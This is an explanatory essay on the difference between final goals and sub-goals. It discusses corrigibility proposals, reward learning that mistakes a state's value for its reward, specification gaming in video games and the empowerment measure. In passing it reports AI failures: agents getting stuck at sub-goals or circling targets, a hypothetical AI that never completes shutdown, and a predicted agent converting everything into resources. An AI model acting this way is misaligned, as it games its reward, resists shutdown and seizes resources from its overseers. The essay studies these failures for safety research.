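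It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the computer's calculation. The experimenters told people in the first group that the sub-goal would help them, which may have made them more confident or more careful. No one received a sub-goal that an ordinary person had thought of. Players could see from the screen that Crowding amplified itself, and the researchers had predicted that a good sub-goal would include bringing it to zero, so an experienced manager might have given the same advice without running simulations.

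## How does a sub-goal differ from a final goal?

A woman who walks to the post office by way of a café may want nothing from the café itself. If so, she has no reason to go there once she hears that the post office has closed. But if she also enjoys sitting in the café, she may go anyway. Someone who watched her set off on an ordinary day couldn't tell which was true, because a sub-goal and a final goal can lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change.

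### Value that depends on what follows

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of someone who wants chocolate. She plans to buy it at a supermarket, so she wants to drive there, so she wants to get into her car, so she wants her keys. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. She no longer wants the keys, the car or the drive, but she still wants chocolate, so she takes the keys out of her pocket and orders a chocolate pizza.

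Yudkowsky explains the difference using expected utility. The expected utility of an action $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

where $U(O)$ is the utility of an outcome and $P(O \mid A)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia. He gives her survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0, and he thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. Giving her penicillin is therefore worth 0.6 more than withholding it. If he came to believe that the two probabilities were the other way round, it would be worth 0.6 less, and he would try to keep penicillin away from her. Her survival would still have a utility of 1. The value of a sub-goal thus depends on the agent's world model as well as its utility function.

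A final goal still counts in an outcome's favour when other consequences outweigh it. The man wouldn't save his sister if her survival somehow led to a black hole swallowing the Earth, so one could object that final goals depend on consequences too. Yudkowsky answers by counting "she survives and the Earth is destroyed" as a single outcome, with a very low utility because the loss of everyone else outweighs her survival.

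Sub-goals don't appear in the formula, which links actions directly to outcomes. They help an agent work out what its actions will lead to. If getting into a car nearly always makes it possible to drive, the agent can plan how to get in without thinking about the rest of the trip. This shortcut sometimes fails. Someone could get into a locked car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, but this would not help her drive to the shop. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should ignore a sub-goal's usual value when the sub-goal no longer leads to its usual outcome.

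*Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes final value as usually local, meaning that it can be assessed at the event itself, whatever happens later. The value of a means depends on its expected consequences, so adding up the values of several means can count the same benefit more than once. Suppose the man has to drive to the pharmacy, buy the penicillin and inject it. Each step is necessary, so each is worth 0.6, but the three together are also worth 0.6. Adding them gives 1.8, more than the value of his sister's life.

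### Why most goals are sub-goals

Most of the goals people name are steps in a larger plan. A student says her goal is to become a lawyer. If someone asks why, she may mention a good salary, respect and interesting work, and she probably wants at least the salary for the sake of something else. So becoming a lawyer and applying to law school are both sub-goals, even though she might call the first her goal and the second a step towards it.

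People often treat the goal they start with as fixed. A student, for example, could spend years comparing law schools, loans and study methods without asking whether lawyers have the kind of life she wants. She could then graduate at the top of her class and find that she had achieved nothing she cared about.

The larger goal also determines what counts as success. Suppose a manager asks an engineer for a report on her research, and she writes one that only other engineers can follow. If the manager needed it for the company's executives, the report is useless to him even though it is what he asked for.

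People can also mistake a disagreement about means for one about ends. Yudkowsky describes two people who disagree about banning guns because one thinks a ban would reduce crime and the other thinks it would increase crime. Both want less crime, which is itself a sub-goal if they want it for the sake of people's lives and happiness. He suggests people ask whether they would still want something if it no longer led to the other things they want, but warns that they often get the answer wrong.

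### Limits that come with a sub-goal

A sub-goal may differ from a final goal in more than its weaker support. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that an agent also pursues the two differently. They imagine a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. She doesn't mind if her oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she has to go out for cocoa powder first, and she minds very much if the oven melts ten minutes after she gets it. She also can't break the eggs or spill the milk in her rush to the shop. Her sub-goal comes with unstated limits, because she has to get the cocoa without making the other steps much harder.

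In their next example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake, which becomes a sub-goal. The chef doesn't know what other customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any of the likely dishes might need. She also shares the kitchen, so if she uses some eggs, she has to put the rest back where the other chefs expect them or tell the others where they are. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that sub-goals also require being predictable and letting others know what one is doing.

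If the cake were her final goal, she might take all the clean plates, counter space and money she could get. Since it is a sub-goal, she leaves these things available for the other chefs, and may even clean a counter she doesn't need.

The baker's case fits Yudkowsky's account well. She values cocoa only because it helps her bake a cake, which also requires the oven and the eggs. The driver doesn't rip off her car door for the same reason. But the limits on how someone pursues a sub-goal depend on the larger goal. Someone who knew only that the baker wanted cocoa couldn't work out that she needed to protect the eggs, and she will stop protecting them once the cake is baked.

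A reader of the essay suggested another explanation, that the baker is careful because she has several sub-goals, none important enough to override the others. This seems right, and it means an agent can pursue a sub-goal destructively. If cocoa were the only thing the baker could not easily replace, she might wreck half her kitchen to get it.

### Could an agent have only sub-goals?

The chef considers her colleagues because they serve the same restaurant, but she might not care about a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell try to extend her consideration to him. They start from the idea that many different final goals require the same things, and argue that an agent that avoided interfering with those things would rarely interfere with anyone, whatever that person's final goals were.

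They then ask whether the agent needs a final goal at all. They propose building an AI whose highest goals are like sub-goals, with the same limits on how it may pursue them. They hope it would be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it, for example by changing its goals or shutting it down. It would stay out of people's way, act predictably and make it easy for them to find out what it was doing. They present this as a research idea and have not yet defined the limits formally.

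Max Harms, another researcher who works on corrigibility, objected in the comments that the chefs cooperate because they want the same thing. Two agents who knew they shared a final goal would also put the eggs back where the other could find them. He asked why the story had no restaurant owner, who would normally direct the chefs. He also predicted that an agent without a final goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything, and asked why such an agent, if it had money, would let him spend it.

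Wentworth and Lorell replied that he was thinking about separate agents, while they meant a single problem divided into parts. Each part has limits that protect the others, and Wentworth and Lorell hope roughly the same limits appear whatever the final goal is. An agent that respected those limits could build batteries and robots, but only in ways that left room for other people's plans and made the robots easy for others to use.

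Harms accepted that he had misunderstood them and restated the idea in a way they endorsed. An agent can protect its final goal by checking each action against it, but this takes a lot of computation when the agent pursues many sub-goals at once. With ten sub-goals and five possible next actions for each, it would have to check $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly ten million. The agent can instead restrict itself to small, local and reversible changes, which are unlikely to spoil anything. It needs to know its final goal to check actions against it, but it may not need to know that goal to follow these restrictions.

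He still doubted that this would work, because he thought strict limits are usually either easy to get around or so tight that the agent can hardly do anything. When an action looks unusually hard to reverse, a corrigible agent avoids this problem by asking the person it works for, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent doesn't necessarily work for anyone.

Another reader pointed out that a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation. The chefs then can't cook for several weeks, though closing may be the best thing for the restaurant. A rule against interfering with other sub-goals would forbid the closure.

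One suggestion is for the agent to set internal prices instead of following strict rules. If the cake needs the oven for an hour, and a roast could earn the restaurant $30 in that time, the agent would count that $30 as a cost of the cake and bake it only if it was worth more. It could close the restaurant if the renovation was worth more than the lost meals. The authors agreed that prices could express their idea, and said they hadn't expected the limits to be strict. Harms thought that some damage, such as to the agent's reputation, might be too hard to price, so that the agent would still need cautious rules and would have to consider exceptions one by one.

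The argument gets weaker the further it gets from the kitchen example. The baker's limits are real, and so are the chef's, provided she and her colleagues want the same thing. But the claim that most final goals lead to the same limits is a hope. Even if it is true, those limits protect only what most agents need. One reader observed that a chef's rules do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another remembered a friend who played loud music in the woods at night, too far from other people to bother them, but worried about the sleeping squirrels. An agent that didn't care about squirrels, or about anyone who does, would have no reason to turn the music down.

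Readers also noted that the argument fails in war and law enforcement, where interfering with someone else's plans can be the whole point.

The proposal to drop the final goal has another problem. On Yudkowsky's account, a sub-goal gets its value from what it leads to, so a chain of sub-goals that leads to nothing valuable has no value. A reader suggested making the chain a loop, so that the agent does A in order to do B and B in order to do A. But an agent that wants ovens only to earn money, and money only to buy ovens, has no more reason to pursue both than to pursue neither. A designer could make the agent pursue them anyway, but the agent would then be treating them as final goals. The limits don't supply a purpose either, because an agent can avoid interfering with anyone by doing nothing. Someone would have to give it a task, which would raise Harms's question about the restaurant's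 owner again.

### Strategies that harden into goals

Wentworth and Lorell would like to do without final goals, but they still assume that final goals clearly differ from sub-goals. Richard Ngo thinks the distinction itself is confused. He compares it to dividing genes into final genes, which evolution preserves for their own sake, and instrumental genes, which help to pass the final ones on. Plants keep their genes for chlorophyll because those genes came early and many later ones came to depend on them, so replacing them now would break too much. Someone who called them final genes would correctly predict that a plant's other genes would evolve in ways that helped to pass them on, but would be wrong to think that evolution preserves them for their own sake.

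Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People start with a few early values and find strategies for satisfying them. Some strategies become goals, which need strategies of their own. A girl might start playing the piano to please her parents and still play every day long after they have died. Ngo would describe her goals by which ones have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without dividing them into sub-goals and final goals.

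His critics replied that many people work for decades without coming to love their jobs, and that people can love something the first time they try it, even if it served no earlier goal. One critic also defended the distinction by arguing that a sub-goal depends on a belief about what it will achieve. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it is healthy will stop if she learns that it isn't, while someone who likes the taste will carry on. It is hard to see what similar mistake the second person could be making.

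This test can give intermediate results. Suppose a man who eats spinach five times a week learns that it has no effect on his health, and he cuts back to twice a week instead of stopping. *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy tutorial from the University of Hong Kong, points out that the same thing can be valuable both as a means and for its own sake. Ngo is probably right that people's goals form a continuum and change over time, and Yudkowsky also thinks that the human brain mixes the two kinds of value. But we can still ask how much of a goal would remain if it stopped leading to anything else.

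Ngo also thinks this hardening can be good, because new goals can satisfy the old ones while going far beyond them. A critic compared a mind to a small research charity that grows into a huge company. It hires executives and lawyers to serve its mission, but they gradually replace that mission with profit and public relations. The critic suggested that if the founders could press a button to prevent this without any downside, they should.

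Ngo answered a similar objection by arguing that an agent can't create a goal without making it partly final, just as a company can't hire employees without giving them some influence over its culture. This may be true of people, but it is less clear why it should be true of every agent, since a planning program can delete a sub-goal as soon as it has served its purpose. Sub-goals reduce the search an agent has to do, which explains why agents adopt them but gives no reason to keep one that has become useless.

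A later reply to Ngo proposes replacing the distinction with one between managed and unmanaged goals. Suppose a person wants caffeine and decides on coffee, and part of her mind starts working out how to get some. If the coffee machine is broken and she decides to have tea instead, she doesn't want that part to keep pushing her towards the café. A managed process works within limits and can be changed or stopped by a higher one, while an unmanaged process has no higher process controlling it. The proposal treats this as a matter of degree, though most cases fall near one end or the other.

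On this view, limits meant to prevent a few harmful thoughts also block many useful ones, so closely managing a process makes it less capable. The alternative is to choose processes that can be trusted to cooperate without supervision. The evidence for this view is its author's own observation, and no experiment tests it.

The proposal helps explain why a person can switch from coffee to tea so easily. But whether something controls a goal is separate from why the agent values it. An employee may love work that her manager closely controls, and a person who answers to no one may save money only for what it will buy.

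### When a machine mistakes a means for an end

If strategies can become goals, it matters how much harm even a slight shift could do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this in machines that learn what people want from their choices. Suppose a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables has mistaken a means for an end.

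Marklund and colleagues show that such a mistake can be disastrous, though it might seem harmless because the assistant would at least do what the woman would have done. Their example has three states, which can be pictured as a delivery robot's rounds. The robot waits in a lobby, where it has a 1 in 15 chance each minute of getting through a door into a corridor. It loses 1 point for each minute in the corridor. From there, it can either stay or deliver a parcel, which earns 20 points and takes it back to the lobby.

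A robot that always delivers takes 17 minutes per round on average, with 15 in the lobby, one in the corridor and one making the delivery. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 1.12 a minute. The worst a robot could do is enter the corridor and stay there, which earns −1 a minute.

The corridor is still a valuable place to be, because a delivery can follow immediately. Marklund and colleagues give the equations for this value, which measures how much better off the robot is in each place given what it can expect to earn from there. Suppose someone writes a reward that is 85% true reward and 15% value:

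| Place | True reward | Value, compared with the lobby | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Delivery | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Under the mixed reward, a delivery earns far more than a minute in the corridor, but the robot can make a delivery only once every 17 minutes. Delivering therefore earns about 1.26 a minute, while staying in the corridor earns about 1.66. A robot that maximises the mixed reward will enter the corridor and never leave, which is the worst possible result under the true reward.

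With these numbers, the robot gets stuck if value makes up more than about 12.6% of the mixture. If a delivery were worth 1,000 and the door opened only once in 100 minutes, just over 1% would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, causes this failure if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

They also show how the mistake could arise. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips and ask which they prefer. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips, but people may also consider where each clip leaves the robot. If they do, and the clips show single steps from the same starting place, with enough data the method learns the value of each place instead of its reward. The robot then gets stuck if a delivery is worth more than about 1.08. With longer clips, the method learns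 a mixture of value and reward.

Similar behaviour has appeared in video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. One agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In a boat race, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it circled repeatedly through the same targets without finishing the lap.

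Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of failure when the best states are hard to revisit but the agent can often return to states that lead to them and bring little reward themselves. An AI therapist might meet both conditions, because it can cure a patient of compulsive handwashing only once but can credit itself every week for getting him to resist for a minute. An AI rewarded for steps towards shutting down might likewise keep taking those steps without ever shutting down.

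The therapist and the shutdown case are thought experiments, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. The games show that agents can get stuck at a sub-goal, but because they gave large rewards for progress, they don't show that a slight confusion is enough to cause this outside the model.

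An agent learns faster if its designer rewards sub-goals, because it doesn't have to wait for the final reward. Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to do this in 1999. The designer gives the agent extra reward for progress and takes it back when the agent loses that progress. The robot could get 16.8 for entering the corridor, nothing for staying, 2.1 for going on to deliver and −18.9 for returning to the lobby. The extra rewards add up to zero over each round, so the robot still does best by delivering. But the designer has to keep them separate from the true reward, which is difficult if she learned both from the same human choices.

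## Does an agent without long-term goals lose useful options?

An agent can want something for its own sake without wanting anything far off. Someone who cares only about a good dinner tonight has a final goal and a short horizon. She can plan, use sub-goals and commit to them within that horizon. But she has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain beyond it, so she misses the options that accepting such losses would open up.

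### Ten periods of work

Suppose an agent lives for ten periods. It can either do simple work and earn 1 in every period, or train for three periods, earning nothing, and then earn 2 in each of the remaining seven. Over its life, it earns 14 if it trains and 10 if it doesn't.

Now suppose the agent counts only what it will earn in the next $h$ periods, including the current one. If $h$ is at least 3, simple work is worth $h$ and training is worth $2(h-3)$. Training is worth more when

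$$2(h-3) > h, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h > 6$$

| Periods the agent counts | Simple work | Training first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |

An agent that looks three periods ahead sees that it would earn 3 by working and 0 by training, so it works. It makes the same comparison every period and never trains. An agent that starts training after $k$ periods of work earns $14-k$ in total, so each period of delay lowers its total by only 1. After four periods of work, training no longer earns more than continuing with simple work.

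If this agent were made to complete the first period of the training course, it would still quit afterward. With two periods left, it would compare 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 with 3 and leave. It would stay only if one period were left, because it would then compare 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 with 3.

An agent can make up for a short horizon if it has a good estimate of what its training will be worth later. At the end of period 3, a trained agent can expect to earn 7 more over the rest of its life than an untrained one. An agent that looked only three periods ahead but included that 7 in the value of training would compare 7 with 3 and choose to train. But someone would first have to find that number by looking further ahead or by watching other workers.

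Even an agent with a long horizon won't train if it discounts later earnings heavily enough. With a discount factor of 0.8 per period, simple work is worth about 4.5 to it today and training about 4.0, so it chooses simple work. It would choose training only if its discount factor were above about 0.84.

An agent that cares about all ten periods may still not look for the best way to use them. The essay *Humans are not automatically strategic* points out that many people go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. It argues that people don't automatically ask how they would know whether they had achieved a goal, or test unfamiliar methods. Instead, they often do whatever feels connected with the goal, like an aspiring comedian who watches old cartoons. An agent that wants 14 but never finds out what trained workers earn may end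 up with 10, as the short-sighted agent does.

### Short-term goals that undo each other

An agent can earn less than the short-sighted agent's 10 if each of its goals lasts only a short time and pursuing the next one undoes what it has achieved. Suppose its goal in period 1 is to pass the first part of the course, its goal in period 2 is to have some money, and it keeps alternating. Suppose too that it forgets the first part unless it takes the second part immediately afterwards. It achieves all ten of its goals, but it passes the first part five times and earns only 5.

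If the agent remembered what it had learned, it would finish the course in period 5, having worked in periods 2 and 4. It could then earn 2 in each of the last five periods, bringing its total to 12. Interrupting the course therefore lowers its total by 2, and forgetting lowers it by another 7.

Each of these goals is fine on its own, and the agent could discover the problem only by looking at several periods together. An intention to finish the course would also prevent the problem, since Bratman's planning agents don't keep reconsidering what they have decided. The intention would need to last only three periods, but an agent with a three-period horizon would have no reason to form it.

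### Whose loss is it?

One could object that 14 is better than 10 only for someone who adds up all ten periods. The short-sighted agent compared 3 with 0 and chose 3. It made no mistake by its own standard, so anyone who says it lost 4 is judging it by a standard it doesn't hold.

This objection fails if the agent holds that standard but can't meet it. Someone may want to earn as much as possible over her life but find it hard to think more than three periods ahead. She loses 4 by her own standard, whereas an agent that foresees all ten periods but doesn't care about the later ones does not.

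An agent that counts only three periods may later wish it had trained, but that doesn't show that it chose badly. In period 4 it would rather be trained, since it would then earn 6 in the three periods it counts instead of 3. But by then the sacrifice would be in the past, and almost anyone would like to benefit from an earlier self's sacrifice. A long-sighted agent in period 4 might equally wish that it had skipped meals in period 1 to save money. To show that the short-sighted agent chose badly, a critic has to weigh the later periods against the earlier ones, which the agent refused to do.

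A better reply is that an agent with a moving three-period window contradicts itself. In period 1 it gives no weight to period 4, so it would sell its period-4 earnings for a penny. In period 2, period 4 enters its window, and it would pay almost 1 to cancel the sale, though it has learned nothing new. If a trader made it the same kind of offer in each of the first seven periods, it would keep only its first three periods' earnings and seven pennies, ending its life with 3.07 instead of 10. This criticism relies only on the agent's own choices, but it applies to the moving window and not to impatience in general. The agent with a discount factor of 0.8 also doesn't train, but it always counts each period as worth 80% of the one before it, so it never has to buy back what it sold in this way.

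Some philosophers hold that we should judge an agent's whole life, whatever the agent thinks. The essay *Rational life plans* quotes John Rawls's view that a person's good depends on the long-term plan that is most rational for him. On this view, the agent loses 4 even if it doesn't care. But the essay also gives reasons to doubt that people can have such plans in the form Rawls describes. Someone in her twenties can't foresee the world she will live in at ninety, and her tastes and character will change, partly because of what she chooses to do. An agent that trained and then came to hate skilled work might not be better off with 14. Even if a whole-life plan is possible, Rawls's view gives an agent that cares only about the present no reason to want one.

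*Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution* (O'Connor, 2013) discusses Kant's example of a man who could develop a useful talent but prefers to enjoy himself. Kant accepts that a whole society could live this way, but he thinks no rational being could will it, because talents serve "all sorts of possible purposes". This is close to saying that the idle man is wasting useful options.

O'Connor replies that Kant begs the question by assuming that the man already cares about justifying his life and about what kind of person he becomes. He adds that a talent's usefulness depends on what a society happens to want, which is a poor basis for a law of reason. An idle person still thinks and makes judgements, so O'Connor sees no ground for calling him irrational. He seems to be right. Someone has reason to acquire a skill because it would serve many possible purposes only if they have some of those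 purposes, expect to have them or care about someone who does.

An employer who needs a worker to bring in 14 would be right not to hire the short-sighted agent. The agent is unsuited to the employer's goals, but that doesn't show that it reasoned badly.

Another way to answer the objection is to show that a long-term goal benefits the agent straight away. Suppose each period of training were worth 1.1 to the agent because it cared about the work it was training for. Three periods of training would then be worth 3.3, compared with 3 for three periods of simple work, so even an agent that looked only three periods ahead would train. This reply doesn't rely on anyone else's standard, but it works only if having a goal makes the work towards it more worthwhile.

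### Frankfurt on why final goals are useful

Having a final goal can be useful even if reaching it leads to nothing further. This may sound odd because, as Frankfurt (2009) explains in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, people call something useful when it leads to an end beyond itself. But someone building a model ship may have no further use for the finished ship and still benefit from the goal of finishing it, which gives them something to do every evening.

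In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt imagines a person who wants everything only for the sake of something else. She would have plenty to do, but she would never reach anything she wanted for itself, so nothing would give her a sense of real achievement. He develops the argument in *The Reasons of Love*, which Moran (2007) discusses in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*. If every activity only prepares for another, none is ever finished. People would come to see what they do as empty and would tend to lose interest in it. They need final goals for their sub-goals to have a point.

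This argument supports having final goals, but not necessarily long-term ones, since a good dinner tonight can be a final goal. Tiberius's review of *Doing Valuable Time* (2018) quotes a similar account by philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, who thinks a meaningful life is one spent on ends that a person judges she has reason to value for their own sake. A person could meet this condition with a series of short projects.

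Frankfurt says that a person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, at least until she has reached it, and tries to revive the desire if it fades. Someone who just wants to flick a crumb off the table, by contrast, wouldn't mind if the desire disappeared. An agent that merely wanted to be trained might stop wanting it in period 2, but one that cared about being trained would try to keep the desire.

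Moran raises several problems for the argument. A parent or a musician never finishes being one, but doesn't find this empty. He also doubts that anyone could live entirely without final goals. A man may work only to pay the rent, and pay the rent only to have somewhere to live, but it is hard to continue this chain without reaching something he values for itself. Frankfurt himself says that useful activity has some intrinsic value just because it is useful. If so, a life can still be empty, but not because it contains nothing pursued for its own sake.

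Moran thinks that Frankfurt has larger goals in mind, the kind that hold a life together. Playing tennis for its own sake doesn't do this, since a person can play half-heartedly or get tired of the game. And someone may enjoy both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker without wanting her tastes to share a theme. Moran can't see what reason anyone could give her to want more unity if she doesn't care about it. Frankfurt thus faces much the same difficulty as the critic of the short-sighted agent. His claim that people lose interest when nothing matters for its own sake is plausible, but it supports long-term goals only for people who find long projects more absorbing than short ones, as many probably do. A computer program that can't get bored wouldn't get this benefit from a final goal.

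If a goal is useful because of the work it leads to, an easy goal may be less useful than a hard one. Frankfurt imagines a person who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. He thinks a life devoted to pressing it would have less meaning than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied work. Reaching a goal can then be a loss. *The Paradox of the End*, a philosophical essay, concludes that people should both try and not try to achieve their ends, because success would take away what gave their efforts direction. A person can avoid some of this loss by having several goals at once, or a goal that is never completed, like that of Moran's parent.

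### Schmidtz on choosing a goal in order to have one

If goals are useful to have, a person without one has a reason to look for one. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argues that a goal she chooses because it is useful need not be just another sub-goal. His example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school, where she pursues surgery partly as an end in itself.

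Schmidtz calls Kate's original goal, to settle on a career, a "maieutic end", after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by adopting other goals. She chose surgery in order to have a career, but she can pursue it for its own sake, since people's reasons for choosing a goal may differ from their later reasons for pursuing it. If she had wanted only prestige, she would lose her reason to be a surgeon when she stopped caring about prestige. But choosing surgery achieved her goal of settling on a career, so she no longer needs to pursue that goal. She can still value having a career, just as a driver values a parked car but has to chase it only if the brake fails and it rolls away.

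A critic could say that Kate still has a broader goal of finding things to live for, and that everything she does serves it. Schmidtz answers by imagining that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If he had been only a means to having someone to live for, she would start looking for another husband. She can't, because she had become devoted to him in particular.

Schmidtz also explains why a person might want things to live for. Suppose someone starts with only a desire to survive. Once survival is easy, she may notice that she has nothing to survive for, and her will to live may weaken. Final goals strengthen it, and survival becomes a means to achieving them. Her goals then support each other, so she doesn't have to take any of them as simply given. Schmidtz thinks this circle is harmless because each link is a claim about how people actually work.

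Schmidtz accepts that his argument doesn't apply to someone with no desire to live, unless another desire takes its place, such as a desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom. It therefore can't show that every possible agent has a reason to adopt long-term goals. But it can apply to some short-sighted agents, because a person who is bored this afternoon has a reason to find something absorbing to do, even if she doesn't care about next year.

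Schmidtz suggests looking for goals that feel important, suit a person's talents and are hard without being overwhelming, but gives no rule for choosing between them. Coaching children's football may give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, even if she thinks ending hunger matters more. If no goal stands out, she should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it. The training example supports picking one, because an agent that has to choose between two equally good courses loses 1 for every period it spends at work looking for a difference between them.

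### Can usefulness be the reason for adopting a goal?

Kate's devotion to surgery could grow over years. It's less clear that a person can adopt a goal on the spot because it would be useful. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that suggests people can't. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable machine detects the intention, she will get the money in the morning and can keep it whether or not she drinks. She isn't allowed to have herself hypnotised or hire someone to make her drink.

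She has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. Since she expects to have no reason to drink it, she can't sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them; they also need a reason to do what they intend. Another philosopher, David Gauthier, disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to form the intention and then drink, because a person who does so ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither.

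A violinist who wants a successful career might notice that musicians who think about their careers on stage play worse than those who care only about the music. Making music an end in itself would help her career, so her reason for adopting that goal would also differ from her reasons for pursuing it once she has it.

She has a much better chance than the person with the toxin. She doesn't have to change by midnight, and she can listen to great players, choose pieces that move her and spend time with people who love music. She can also find something to love in music, while the toxin has no appeal. When she walks on stage, she has good reason to play well whether or not she is thinking of her career.

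Frankfurt holds that no one can come to love something by will alone, but that people can sometimes arrange their circumstances to make love more likely. Schmidtz describes something similar in his own life. He loves to write, and this may have helped him get a job at a research university. He may have known, when he began to develop the taste, that good things happen to people who love writing. If he still wants to write after he retires, the desire no longer depends on his career.

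The violinist's new goal will sometimes cost her money. Suppose her love of music raises her earnings by 1 in each of seven periods, but once leads her to turn down a dull job that would have paid 3 extra. She still ends up 4 ahead. If she had planned to drop music whenever a dull job paid better, music would have remained a sub-goal, and she might not have played well enough to gain the 7.

So a person can acquire a final goal because it is useful, but usually only by an indirect route that takes time. This is little help to the agent that looks three periods ahead, because it has no reason to try to care about skilled work if the benefits of caring would start only in period 4. It would have to come to love the work by accident or enjoy the course from the start.

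### Keeping options open without a goal

An agent might also train without a particular goal, to be ready for whatever it turns out to want. Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Necessity of Ideals*, says modern culture has long been committed to giving people more and more options. In 1979, the economist David Kreps worked out when it makes sense to prefer more options.

Kreps considers how a person ranks menus, not single dishes. He assumes that her ranking is complete and consistent and that it meets two further conditions. A menu never gets worse when someone adds a dish. And if adding fish to a menu makes no difference to her, adding it to a longer menu that includes all the same dishes makes no difference either. Kreps proved that such a person acts as if she didn't know what she would want later and expected to choose the best dish once she did. For a finite number of dishes, the value of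 a menu $M$ is

$$V(M) = \sum_{s} \max_{x \in M} U(x,s)$$

where $s$ stands for each of the tastes she might turn out to have, and $U(x,s)$ is the value of dish $x$ if she has that taste, with the likelihood of the taste already included.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to want money or a quiet life in each period, and doesn't know in advance which it will want. Skilled work is worth 2 to it when it wants money and nothing when it wants quiet, while simple work is worth 1 either way. An agent that can do only one kind of work averages 1 a period. An agent that can do both averages 1.5, because it can do skilled work when it wants money and simple work when it wants quiet. If training adds skilled work to the agent's options without removing simple work, seven periods of work after training are worth 7 × 1.5 = 10.5, compared with 10 for ten periods without training.

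This agent trains without having settled on a career, but it still needs a long horizon. For an agent that counts $h$ periods, training is worth $1.5(h-3)$, which is more than the $h$ it would get without training only if $h$ is greater than 9. The agent therefore has to care about all ten periods, whereas in the original example it needed to look only seven ahead. An agent without a long-term goal can still prepare for the future, provided that it cares whether its later wants are met.

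Kreps's assumption that a longer menu of options is never worse doesn't hold for everyone. Schmidtz mentions Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to destroy his desire to survive. Ulysses is better off without the option of jumping into the sea.

### Measuring options by control

Kreps's agent values options because it expects to want some of them. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that doesn't refer to wants at all. They called it "empowerment". It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later perceive. For an agent in state $s$ that looks $n$ steps ahead,

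$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's next $n$ actions, $S'$ is what its sensors register afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much someone could learn about one thing from the other:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid a,s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a,s)}{\sum_{b} p(b)\,p(s' \mid b,s)}$$

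The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ that the agent could use to choose its actions. Engineers use the same formula to find how much information a telephone line can carry. Here, the agent uses its actions to send information through the world to its own sensors.

If each action always has the same result in a given situation, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A robot in the middle of an empty room that can stay put or move in four directions has five possible results, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, where two of the moves are blocked, it has three results and about 1.6 bits. In a locked box where it can't move, it has one result and 0 bits. Similarly, an untrained worker who can choose between two jobs has 1 bit of empowerment, and a trained worker who can choose among eight has 3.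 If an office assigned the eight jobs by lottery, the trained worker would have 0 bits, because her choice wouldn't affect which job she got.

A designer can build an agent that seeks situations with high empowerment. Unlike measures of power based on how well an agent could achieve many different goals, empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, and the designer doesn't have to write a reward. Such an agent would train if it looked far enough ahead to find the eight jobs. It would train even if none of them was worth having, because empowerment depends on how many options the agent has, whatever their value, so a choice between eight ways of breaking a plate would also count as 3 bits.

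Such an agent may also never use its options. Suppose each further three-period course qualifies it for eight more jobs. Three courses would raise its empowerment to $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7 bits, if it could still do the two simple jobs, but they would take nine of its ten periods, leaving only one in which to earn 2. It might not work even then if taking a job meant giving up the freedom to choose another. Kreps's agent avoids this mistake because, in his formula, an option adds value only if the agent might want to choose it. It goes to work in period 10 because a further course would be worthless to it.

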